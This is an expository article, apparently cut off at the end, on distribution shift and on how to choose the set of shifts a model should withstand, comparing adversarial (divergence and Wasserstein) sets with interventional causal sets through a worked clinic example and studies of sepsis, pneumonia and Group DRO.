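# Adversarial and interventional distribution shifts, and how to choose the set of shifts a machine-learning model should withstand

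## What a set of shifts is and how it defines robustness

A machine-learning model is fitted to one body of data and then used on new cases. The textbook justification assumes that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, but often they don't. For example, a hospital may buy a different scanner, or an epidemic may change who arrives at the emergency department. Statisticians call such a difference a distribution shift (or dataset shift). A model is robust to a shift if its errors stay acceptably low when that shift happens.

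No model is robust to every shift, so someone has to choose which possible deployment distributions a model should withstand. The collection of these distributions is called a shift set, or in some papers an uncertainty set, ambiguity set or robustness set. Most researchers build the set in one of two ways. An adversarial set contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. An interventional set contains every distribution that would result from changing chosen parts of the data-generating process, as described by a causal model. The choice of set can change which of two models is more robust.

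### Two hospital models on unfamiliar data

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

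A shift in the patients may not explain all of that gap. The University of Michigan's news item on the study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought imprecise, so Epic and the researchers were partly measuring different things. A change in the patients is a more likely cause of what happened in April 2020, when the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. This was three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) offers dataset shift as a possible explanation, and adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

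Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still behaved differently across sites, even though all four had tuned it beforehand. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. By Epic's count, 95 health care organizations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

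It is hard to tell from results like these why accuracy varies between hospitals, because hospitals differ in many ways at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a similar problem with more control in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in a simulated screening task. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

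Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that used only the hospital and ignored the image scored 0.861 on the combined test, and a network could identify which of the two hospitals had produced an image more than 99.9% of the time. A network could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. To find out whether the networks did this, the researchers drew training samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on data from the training hospitals but no better in Indiana. The association between hospital and disease held in the training data but didn't help elsewhere. A designer who had included a change in this association among the shifts to withstand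 would have had reason to distrust the network before using it at another hospital.

### Robust risk

Let X be the features a model uses, Y the outcome it should predict, and P the joint distribution of X and Y in training. Q is their joint distribution in deployment, which nobody knows in advance. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each mistake of a model f is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the expected loss is the error rate. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the f with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is a reasonable way to get a low expected loss under P, but it doesn't guarantee one under Q.

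The robust alternative replaces P with a shift set U and judges f by the worst distribution in it. The robust risk of f is

R(f, U) = sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here E_Q is the average under Q, and sup (the supremum) is the largest value this average takes as Q ranges over U, or the ceiling it approaches if no Q attains a largest value. Training a model to minimize R(f, U) is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use the same quantity to evaluate a fixed model. They search U for the distribution on which the model performs worst, so that developers can find a weakness before deployment.

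If the deployment distribution Q belongs to U, the expected loss in deployment cannot exceed the robust risk R(f, U). There is no such guarantee when Q lies outside U, and Thams and colleagues warn that a set which misses important real-world changes gives a misleadingly optimistic figure. Enlarging U either raises the robust risk or leaves it unchanged. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* that a model designed to withstand a very large set of shifts may do worse on the distributions it actually encounters.

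A small example, adapted from one by Thams and colleagues, puts numbers on this. A clinic wants to predict whether a patient is sick from a single feature, namely whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. (The original also uses the test's result.) Half the patients are sick. Doctors order the test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, which gives these shares of all patients:

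| | Test ordered | No test |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 36.5% | 13.5% |
| Healthy | 13.5% | 36.5% |

Classifier A predicts "sick" when a doctor has ordered the test and "healthy" otherwise. It is wrong about sick patients who weren't tested and healthy patients who were, who together make up 27% of all patients. Classifier B predicts "healthy" for everyone and is wrong about 50%, so ERM would select A.

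Suppose a cautious designer puts every possible distribution into U. One of them consists entirely of sick, untested patients, and both A and B are wrong about every one of these patients. For any classifier f that gives definite answers, U also contains a distribution Q in which every patient has the same features x and the outcome opposite to f(x). All such classifiers therefore have a robust risk of 100%, so robust risk cannot be used to distinguish a good one from a useless one.

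Randomizing the answers helps only a little. If the classifier predicts "sick" with probability p at x, some Q makes it wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, which is at least one half. Tossing a fair coin for every patient therefore gives the lowest worst-case error, and it requires no data. Restricting Q to combinations that occur in training doesn't help, because all four cells of the table contain patients. A larger training sample doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on P. To get a useful guarantee, the designer must exclude some distributions from U, and these cannot be identified from a sample from P alone.

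### The parts of a distribution that can move

The usual names for shifts come from splitting the joint distribution into two factors, which anyone can do in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the features, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome given the features, stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. In a label shift, the distribution of the outcome, P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays the same.

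A shift that changes one factor under one split can change both under the other. Suppose a second clinic has only 10% sick patients, but its doctors order tests at the same rates as before, 73% for sick patients and 27% for healthy ones. This is a label shift, but it also changes P(Y | X), because the probability that a tested patient is sick drops from 73% to 23%. P(X) changes too, with the overall testing rate falling from 50% to 32%. A designer who assumed covariate shift would have excluded this clinic from U without noticing. Thams and colleagues show that a change in testing policy also alters P(Y | X).

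A causal model gives a reason to prefer one split to another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the standard definitions. A structural causal model consists of variables X₁, …, Xₙ and one assignment for each:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ)

PAᵢ are the parents of Xᵢ, the variables that cause it directly. Nᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other assignments, and fᵢ is a fixed function. Arrows from parents to children form the causal graph, which must contain no loops. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

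P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Each factor is a mechanism, the rule by which a variable arises from its direct causes. In the clinic, the graph has a single arrow, from disease to testing. Disease has no direct causes in the graph, so its mechanism is the share of patients who are sick. The mechanism of testing is the pair of rates at which doctors test sick and healthy patients.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, as when the clinic decides to test everyone. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, and therefore the conditional distribution, as when doctors become more sparing with tests. Schölkopf and colleagues also count unplanned changes, such as a drift in people's tastes, as interventions.

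They illustrate the appeal of the causal split with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the physics is the same. If the split is instead into temperature and then altitude given temperature, neither factor carries over from one country to the other. The causal split relies on the principle that changing one mechanism does not change the others. They also hypothesize that small shifts usually affect only a few mechanisms. There is some reason to doubt this for hospitals, since a new hospital can bring different patients, doctors and equipment all at once.

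Splitting the joint distribution against the causal order can also produce shifts that could never happen. In a fuller version of the clinic example, Thams and colleagues let age influence both disease and testing. Suppose an analyst writes the joint distribution as P(disease) P(test | disease) P(age | test, disease) and changes only the middle factor. The result is still a valid probability distribution, but the mix of ages changes too, even though a change in testing cannot alter patients' ages.

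### Which part, which direction, how far

Whoever writes down a shift set decides which parts of the distribution may move, in which direction, and how far. Leaving one of these open is also a decision. Let π be the share of patients who are sick, a the share of the sick who get a test, and b the share of the healthy who get one. Then

error of A = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b

error of B = π

If only the disease rate can change, and it can take any value, B's error can reach 100%. A is wrong about 27% of patients whatever π is, because 1 − a and b are both 0.27. If only testing can change, B's error stays at 50%, while A's reaches 100% when doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick. The two sets of shifts therefore lead to opposite choices of classifier, and nothing in the training data favours one set over the other.

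Direction matters even within a single mechanism. With half the patients sick, A's error depends only on the gap between a and b. If a shortage of supplies cuts both testing rates by 20 percentage points, the gap survives and A's error is still 27%. If the rate falls by 20 points for the sick and rises by 20 for the healthy, the error is 47%. (A's immunity to a general cut is a peculiarity of so simple a rule. In the simulation by Thams and colleagues, where the model also uses test results, a general fall in testing hurts more than a general rise.)

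The comparison also depends on how far the distribution can shift, since 47% is slightly better than B's 50% but 100% is much worse. The radius of the shift set limits that distance. Thams and colleagues find the unlimited worst case implausible, because it would mean testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. They argue that a realistic set often needs a bound on the size of the shift.

### Adversarial and interventional sets

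In this literature, "adversarial" describes a worst-case calculation, which covers real attackers but doesn't require them. Singh and colleagues present DRO as a game in which one player picks a model to make the expected loss small and the other picks Q from U to make it large. The second player represents the requirement that the loss be low for every Q in U. A shift may be unintentional, as when a rural hospital's patients happen to be older, or it may be an attack, such as the changes to images that Schölkopf and colleagues mention, which are too small for people to notice but cause a vision system to confuse traffic signs. Interventional sets also call for a worst case, since their robust risk is also a supremum. They differ from adversarial sets in the rule for which distributions they include.

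Singh and colleagues drew the contrast between the two rules in 2021. On the adversarial side stands the set

U = {Q : D(Q ‖ P) ≤ δ}

where D is a divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P, and δ is the radius. In most such work P and Q are joint distributions of all the variables. On the interventional side stands the set of all distributions that result when an intervention gives chosen variables new distributions, and it has no δ.

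They object to adversarial sets because a distance on joint distributions is a poor way to describe plausible shifts. They imagine a model for diabetics that moves from a large city hospital to a small rural one, where the ages differ. A doctor would like to specify that ages may change while the effect of a drug at a given age does not, but a single radius cannot capture that distinction. The same problem arises in the clinic example. For A, the worst distribution within a given distance of P has more untested sick and tested healthy patients. For B, it has more sick patients, even if everyone at the clinic knows that the disease rate is stable.

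An interventional set can state exactly that testing may change but disease may not. The objection is that it then allows any change in testing. With squared error as the loss, the best model against arbitrary interventions on the features predicts the outcome from its parents alone, provided that the outcome's own mechanism stays fixed. Disease in the clinic has no parents, so this model makes a constant prediction, as B does. Thams and colleagues likewise describe a model that ignores everything about testing as a simple product of causal reasoning, and as overly conservative when shifts are limited. By choosing B, the clinic accepts an error of 50% instead of 27% on its present patients to protect against a testing policy that no doctor would adopt.

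Both objections are fair criticisms of common practice, but neither defect is inherent to its family. Singh and colleagues themselves cite earlier methods that limit the distance for the features alone, and others that limit the strength of interventions in linear models. They propose using a divergence to bound interventions on the variables that an expert expects to shift.

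## Adversarial shifts that reweight the training data

What an adversarial set contains depends on how one measures the distance between Q and P. The most common measures compare the two distributions one outcome at a time. Let L(x, y) be the density ratio, the probability of (x, y) under Q divided by its probability under P. If L is 2 for untested sick patients, they are twice as common in deployment as in training. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work with f-divergences, which average a penalty on this ratio:

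D(Q ‖ P) = E_P[f(L)]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so P itself has distance zero. Averaging the loss under Q is the same as averaging L times the loss under P, so the robust risk becomes

R = sup over L of E_P[L · ℓ], where L ≥ 0, E_P[L] = 1 and E_P[f(L)] ≤ δ

In game terms, the opponent chooses a weight for every kind of case in the training data. The weights must average 1, so raising the weight on some cases requires lowering it on others. Reweighting cannot introduce a case that has zero probability under the training distribution P, because any multiple of zero is zero.

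Most papers use one of three penalties. In the last column, λ and η are numbers that depend on the radius and the losses, and (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Divergence | Penalty f(L) | Weights in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | L log L − L + 1 | proportional to exp(ℓ/λ) |
| Chi-squared | ½(L − 1)² | proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | 0 if L ≤ 1/α, otherwise infinite | 1/α if ℓ > η, 0 if ℓ < η |

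### The worst subpopulation of a given size

CVaR, a measure borrowed from finance, is the easiest of the three to interpret. It caps the density ratio at 1/α, for some α between 0 and 1. Under this cap αQ never exceeds P, so P is a mixture of Q, with share α, and some other distribution. Q therefore describes a subpopulation that makes up a share α of the training population. Conversely, any subpopulation with at least that share satisfies the cap. The robust risk is therefore the average loss in the worst-off subpopulation of share α.

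A short argument shows how to compute it without searching through subpopulations. Take any number η. Because L averages 1,

E_P[L · ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α

The inequality holds because L is at most 1/α where the loss exceeds η, and at least 0 where it doesn't. To turn it into an equality, set η so that a share α of the losses lies above it, give those cases weight 1/α and give the others weight 0. (If several cases have a loss of exactly η, they share whatever weight is left over.) So

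CVaR = min over η of { η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α }

Optimizers call this the dual form of the problem. It replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number.

Classifier A in the clinic, which predicts "sick" for tested patients and "healthy" for the rest, has a loss of 1 for 27% of patients and 0 for the others. For η between 0 and 1, the expression in braces is η + 0.27(1 − η)/α. This is linear in η, so its minimum is either 0.27/α (at η = 0) or 1 (at η = 1). Values of η outside this range never give less, so A's worst error is min(1, 0.27/α).

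At α = 0.5 the error is 54%. The opponent doubles the weight of untested sick patients and of tested healthy ones, from 13.5% to 27% each, and fills the remaining 46% with patients whom A classifies correctly. If half of those patients are sick, the clinic's doctors test 46% of the sick and 54% of the healthy. At α = 0.27 the error reaches 100%, because A's mistakes can fill the whole subpopulation. Every healthy patient then gets a test and no sick patient does, the policy that Thams and colleagues considered implausible.

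For the chi-squared divergence, Duchi and Namkoong give the dual

R = min over η of { √(1 + 2δ) · √E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η }

The square gives more weight to cases whose losses are further above η. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) sets the radius to ½(1/α − 1)². When α is at most one half, this radius is large enough to include every subpopulation of share α, but it also includes other distributions, so the bound is looser. At α = 0.5 the radius is ½, and A's worst error is 71%, compared with 54% under the cap.

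The KL dual follows from the general formula in Duchi and Namkoong:

R = inf over λ > 0 of { λδ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

The exponential makes this the most sensitive of the three to extreme losses. If the losses have such a heavy tail that E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is infinite for every λ, the robust risk is also infinite.

### Training on the hardest cases

Zhai and colleagues give a training algorithm that also handles outliers. Without the outlier handling, each step draws a batch of training examples, computes the current model's loss on each, and finds the η that minimizes the dual on that batch. It then keeps η fixed and changes the model's parameters by one gradient step that reduces the dual. With CVaR, a batch of 100 and α = 0.2, the gradient step uses only the 20 examples with the highest losses and weights them equally. With chi-squared, an example's weight in the gradient is proportional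 to the amount by which its loss exceeds η. In both cases the weights change during training, because the hardest examples for one version of the model may be easy for the next.

Duchi and Namkoong instead compute the worst-case weights over the entire training set at each step. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) fix η, train on the squared excess loss, and repeat for other values of η.

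This approach is attractive because nobody has to know who the vulnerable people are. Hashimoto and colleagues considered services such as speech recognition, which may work badly for speakers with a minority accent. Those speakers may then stop using the service, leaving even fewer of them in the next version's training data. If every group makes up at least a known share of the users, a large enough chi-squared set includes each group's distribution, so the robust risk is an upper bound on each group's loss.

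The researchers tested this on text autocompletion, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. One thousand online workers retyped tweets with the help of models trained on various mixtures of the two. The researchers then simulated how the user base would evolve. Robust training raised the minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority. But the researchers advise against using the method for decisions on loans, crime or admissions, because the worst-off subpopulation it finds may not be a demographic group that anyone wants to protect.

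Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on handwritten images mixed with a small number of typewritten ones, and tested them on typewritten digits. Their chi-squared set had a radius of 50, large enough to include every subpopulation that makes up 1% of the data. When 10% of the training images were typewritten, the error on typewritten digits was 2.1% with ERM and 0.6% with robust training. Robust training raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. The results of a second test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, are harder to interpret. For the hardest breed, the robust model's five best guesses included the right answer 17% of the time, compared with 3% for ERM, but accuracy over all breeds also rose, from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that some of this gain came from less overfitting, since robust training with a small radius is known to reduce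 it.

Protection against larger shifts can also require more training data. Duchi and Namkoong consider penalties that grow like L^k. A smaller k allows larger density ratios and so gives a larger set of shifts. For k of 2 or more, the excess robust risk of the trained model shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. For k = 1.5, it shrinks roughly like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much. No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors, because the robust risk can depend on high losses so rare that a small sample may miss them.

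These guarantees concern the worst distribution in the set. ERM may have a lower loss on any other distribution, as Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that existing DRO theory covers the training distribution or the worst case, but rarely a given deployment distribution. They prove bounds for a given deployment distribution, but for sets that use a transport distance, which measures how far data points move. Those bounds don't carry over directly to sets built from density ratios.

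### When the worst case leads back to ordinary training

Classifier B, which predicts "healthy" for everyone, is wrong about half the patients, so its worst error under the cap is min(1, 0.5/α). This is never lower than A's, so ranking the classifiers by robust risk never puts B ahead, although B is the better choice if testing can change without limit and the disease rate can't.

This is an instance of a general result by Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. Suppose that a classifier has ordinary error rate e, and that the opponent wants to raise it to e′. Every mistake has the same loss, and f is convex, so the cheapest way is to multiply the weight of all mistakes by e′/e and the weight of all correct answers by (1 − e′)/(1 − e). The resulting distance from P is

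e · f(e′/e) + (1 − e) · f((1 − e′)/(1 − e))

The robust risk is the largest e′, up to 1, that keeps this distance within δ. The formula depends on the classifier only through e, so a lower ordinary error means a lower robust risk, and vice versa, as long as the robust risk is below 100%. Classifiers that reach 100% are tied. For the 0-1 loss, an f-divergence set on the joint distribution can therefore lead to exactly the classifier that minimizes ordinary error, at any radius. Choosing between trained models by their robust risk is in effect choosing by ordinary accuracy.

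In practice, classifiers train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. A common substitute is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Hu and colleagues show that the problem partly remains with such losses. If the classifier can be any function and P is known exactly, robust training with common substitutes can again give the decisions that are best for P. For limited models and finite data, they prove a weaker result that applies to classifiers with a single numerical output. Any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

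This result is compatible with the gains on typewritten digits, since a steeper loss can move a limited model towards hard cases, and sometimes those are the cases that matter in deployment. But it removes the general reason to expect a more robust classifier. The result doesn't apply to regression, where mistakes differ in size and two models with the same average loss can have very different tails.

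Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the opponent's freedom to weight each case separately. They propose that the designer sort the training data into groups and let the opponent change only the groups' shares. For a squared penalty and a small enough radius, the robust error then equals the ordinary error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error across groups. If the clinic's groups are the sick and the healthy, the added term is zero for A, which misclassifies 27% of each group. It is large for B, which misclassifies all the sick and none of the healthy.

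They compared the methods on eight datasets, using a KL set with a radius of 0.5, and measured the worst error that a change in the groups' shares could cause. In ten of twelve comparisons, robust training without groups was no better than ERM. Robust training with groups had the lowest error in eleven comparisons and practically tied with ERM in the other. This is not surprising, because the method is designed to reduce the same error that they measured. However, it usually had a higher error on unshifted data.

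### Remixing named groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study a version of this idea with no limit on how far the groups' shares may change. Let P₁, …, P_m be the distributions within m groups. The shift set of Group DRO consists of all their mixtures:

U = { q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m : q_g ≥ 0, q₁ + … + q_m = 1 }

The expected loss on a mixture of groups is the weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss. The robust risk is that group's average loss.

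The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group. After drawing an example from group g, it multiplies q_g by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by q_g. Groups with high losses gain influence until the model improves on them. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The designer must know the group of each training example, but the deployed model doesn't need group information.

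The robust risk depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are the sick and the healthy, only the disease rate can change, and A's robust risk is 27%. If the groups are all four cells of the clinic's table, every classifier that gives definite answers has a robust risk of 100%, because it must give the same answer to all tested patients and is therefore wrong about an entire cell. Grouping by both outcome and shortcut makes sense only if the model has other features to use.

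Sagawa and colleagues chose datasets in which a shortcut predicts the label for most training examples but fails for some. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a network can use the background as a shortcut, although the bird is also in the picture. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. In MultiNLI, a language dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradicts".

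Large neural networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough adjustable parameters to fit practically every training example. Once a network does that, the loss in every group is close to zero, so there is no worst group left for Group DRO to improve. The network may still fail on new members of a rare group because it memorized the few it saw. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large parameter values thousands of times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives the accuracy on new examples from the worst group, in percent, for ERM and then Group DRO.

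| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no gain |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Under standard training, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on other datasets. When regularization kept the network from fitting all the training data, Group DRO was more accurate than ERM on the rare group. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by one to three percentage points. A further correction adds C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, which pushes the training loss lower in smaller groups, where overfitting is worse. Under the strong penalty, this correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

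On images, sampling all groups equally often provides much of the benefit of Group DRO without a worst-case calculation. After tuning, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, less than ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

Theory also gives a reason to expect trouble without such restraints. An overparameterized model can fit the training data in many ways, which differ on new data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for overparameterized linear models and very wide neural networks, reweighting leads to nearly the same solution as ERM. The proof allows the weights to change during training, so it covers most variants of DRO, including those that need no group labels.

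### What a reweighting cannot express

In the digit experiment, robust training helped little on typewritten digits when the training set contained none. It lowered the error on them only from 17.4% to 16.8%, and it raised the error on the digit 6 from 35.6% to 38.4%. The benefit was clearer when the training set included ten typewritten images of each digit, 0.17% of the total. The error on the digit 9 was then 19.0% with ERM and 10.8% with robust training.

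A finite training sample tightens the restriction further, because the algorithm can reweight only the recorded cases, not P itself. A patient whose blood pressure differs slightly from everyone's in the sample lies outside the set, however large δ is. This may matter little when the data include similar patients, but a new scanner could change every image. If the Indiana X-rays in the study by Zech and colleagues were as recognizable as those from the two training hospitals, no reweighting of the training images could have produced them.

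For cases that occur in training, a density ratio measures how much more common a case becomes, but not why. Suppose the clinic considers testing everyone. Half the patients would then be tested and healthy, up from 13.5%, a ratio of 3.7. A CVaR set includes this policy only if α is 0.27 or less. But at α = 0.27 the set also includes a policy of testing all the healthy patients and none of the sick. No cap on the ratio can include one of these policies and exclude the other, even though testing everyone is expensive but sensible and testing only the healthy is absurd.

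The chi-squared divergence does place the absurd policy further away than universal testing, at 1.35 compared with 0.77. But if the clinic set the radius at 0.77 to cover universal testing, it would also be guarding against distributions on which A is wrong for 82% of patients, far more than the 50% under universal testing.

Duchi and Namkoong point out that every distribution in such a set could result from an intervention on some unobserved variable, but they call this correspondence "essentially tautological" and do not specify the interventions. A more practical way to exclude absurd distributions is to reweight only some of the variables, as *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) does for the features.

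### Outliers and wrong labels

A training method that gives more weight to high-loss examples will also give more weight to recording errors. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and α is 0.2. For a model that predicts every true label correctly, the fifth of the data with the highest loss consists entirely of mislabeled examples. CVaR therefore gives these examples all of the weight, instead of the fifth they would get under ERM.

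Zhai and colleagues looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training cases, CVaR and chi-squared training were both less accurate than ERM, on average and in the worst-performing of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training, while the training loss fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining cases, both robust methods became accurate and stable.

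*Contextures* (2025) revisits this experiment and raises the objection that cases with a high loss need not be outliers. Some may be correctly recorded people whom the model serves badly, and these are the people DRO is supposed to help. Removing high-loss cases also makes the task easier for any method. In a second test, Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing known errors, flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM did slightly worse, while both robust methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

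Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary source of outliers. In each batch, the algorithm discards the share ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 100, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, it drops the 5 examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 19, a fifth of the remaining 95. Zhai and colleagues report that DORO performs better and more stably than plain DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and a collection of online comments. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adapts the same filter to a smoother, Bayesian form of DRO, which doesn't compute a worst case but still tends to overemphasize outliers.

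Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, because a cluster of bad data can look just like a minority. Zhai and colleagues consider the question answered and prove guarantees for DORO when ε is at least the true share of outliers. But nobody knows that share in advance, and the filter discards examples based only on their loss. If 2% of the clinic's patients have a rare form of the disease that the model misses, a filter with ε = 0.05 may discard all of them.

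## Adversarial shifts that alter individual data points

Reweighting the training data can't produce a patient whose blood pressure differs slightly from everyone's in the sample. To include such patients, the designer can let the opponent change the cases themselves, with a limit on the total size of the changes. The shift set then contains every distribution the opponent can reach within that limit. The underlying distance is a Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance because it resembles the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another.

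The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes how researchers came to use such sets. Early sets fixed only a few statistics, such as the mean and variance, which very different distributions can share. Later sets contained all distributions near the training data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that when the data are continuous, a Kullback-Leibler set around a finite sample cannot contain the distribution that produced the sample, but a large enough set based on Wasserstein (transport) distance does.

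### Moving cases at a cost

Let c(z′, z) be the cost of changing a case z = (x, y) into z′, with no charge for leaving it alone. A transport plan M is a joint distribution of an original case Z, which follows P, and an altered case Z′, which follows Q. It records how much of each original case ends up where. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan, and the shift set contains every Q within radius ρ:

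W(Q, P) = inf over M of E_M[c(Z′, Z)]

U = {Q : W(Q, P) ≤ ρ}

In the clinic, suppose the cost of changing whether a patient gets a test is 1 and the cost of changing whether the patient is sick is infinite. To make classifier A wrong about another 1% of patients, the opponent must change the testing of 1% of patients, at a cost of 0.01. A's worst error at radius ρ is therefore min(1, 0.27 + ρ). Classifier B ignores the test and is wrong about 50% of patients at any radius, so A is better up to a radius of 0.23 and B is better beyond it. Because the cost function holds the disease rate fixed, this set can rank B ahead of A, which a density-ratio set on the joint distribution could never do.

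The set still includes both sensible and absurd policies. Testing everyone changes the test status of half the patients, which is a distance of 0.5. A set with that radius also includes distributions on which A is wrong about 77% of patients, compared with 50% under universal testing.

### From a budget to a price

As with density ratios, a dual form replaces the search over distributions:

R = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ sup over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ c(z′, z)) ] }

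Here λ is a price per unit of cost. The inner expression is the most that the opponent can get out of one case after paying for the change. To see that every price gives an upper bound on the robust risk, take any Q in the set and its cheapest plan M. Then

E_Q[ℓ(Z′)] = E_M[ℓ(Z′) − λ c(Z′, Z)] + λ E_M[c(Z′, Z)]

The first term can't exceed the average of the inner expression, and the second can't exceed λρ. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that the best λ turns the bound into an equality when the loss and the cost are continuous. For classifier A, λ = 1 gives 0.27 + ρ and λ = 0 gives 1, the two values found above.

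The dual makes the problem much easier to compute, because the opponent now treats each case separately and only the price links them.

### A case with an exact answer

Logistic regression gives a formula that can be worked out by hand. The model has a weight vector w, the features are x, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w · x) is the margin. A positive margin means a correct prediction. Let the cost be the Euclidean distance between the old and new features, with an infinite cost for changing the label.

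Moving a case by a distance t lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖t, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so it goes up by at most ‖w‖t. If the price λ is at least ‖w‖, moving a case never pays. If λ is lower, the opponent can profit without limit by pushing a case ever further to the wrong side, because the loss there rises almost exactly as fast as the margin falls. The best price is therefore ‖w‖, and

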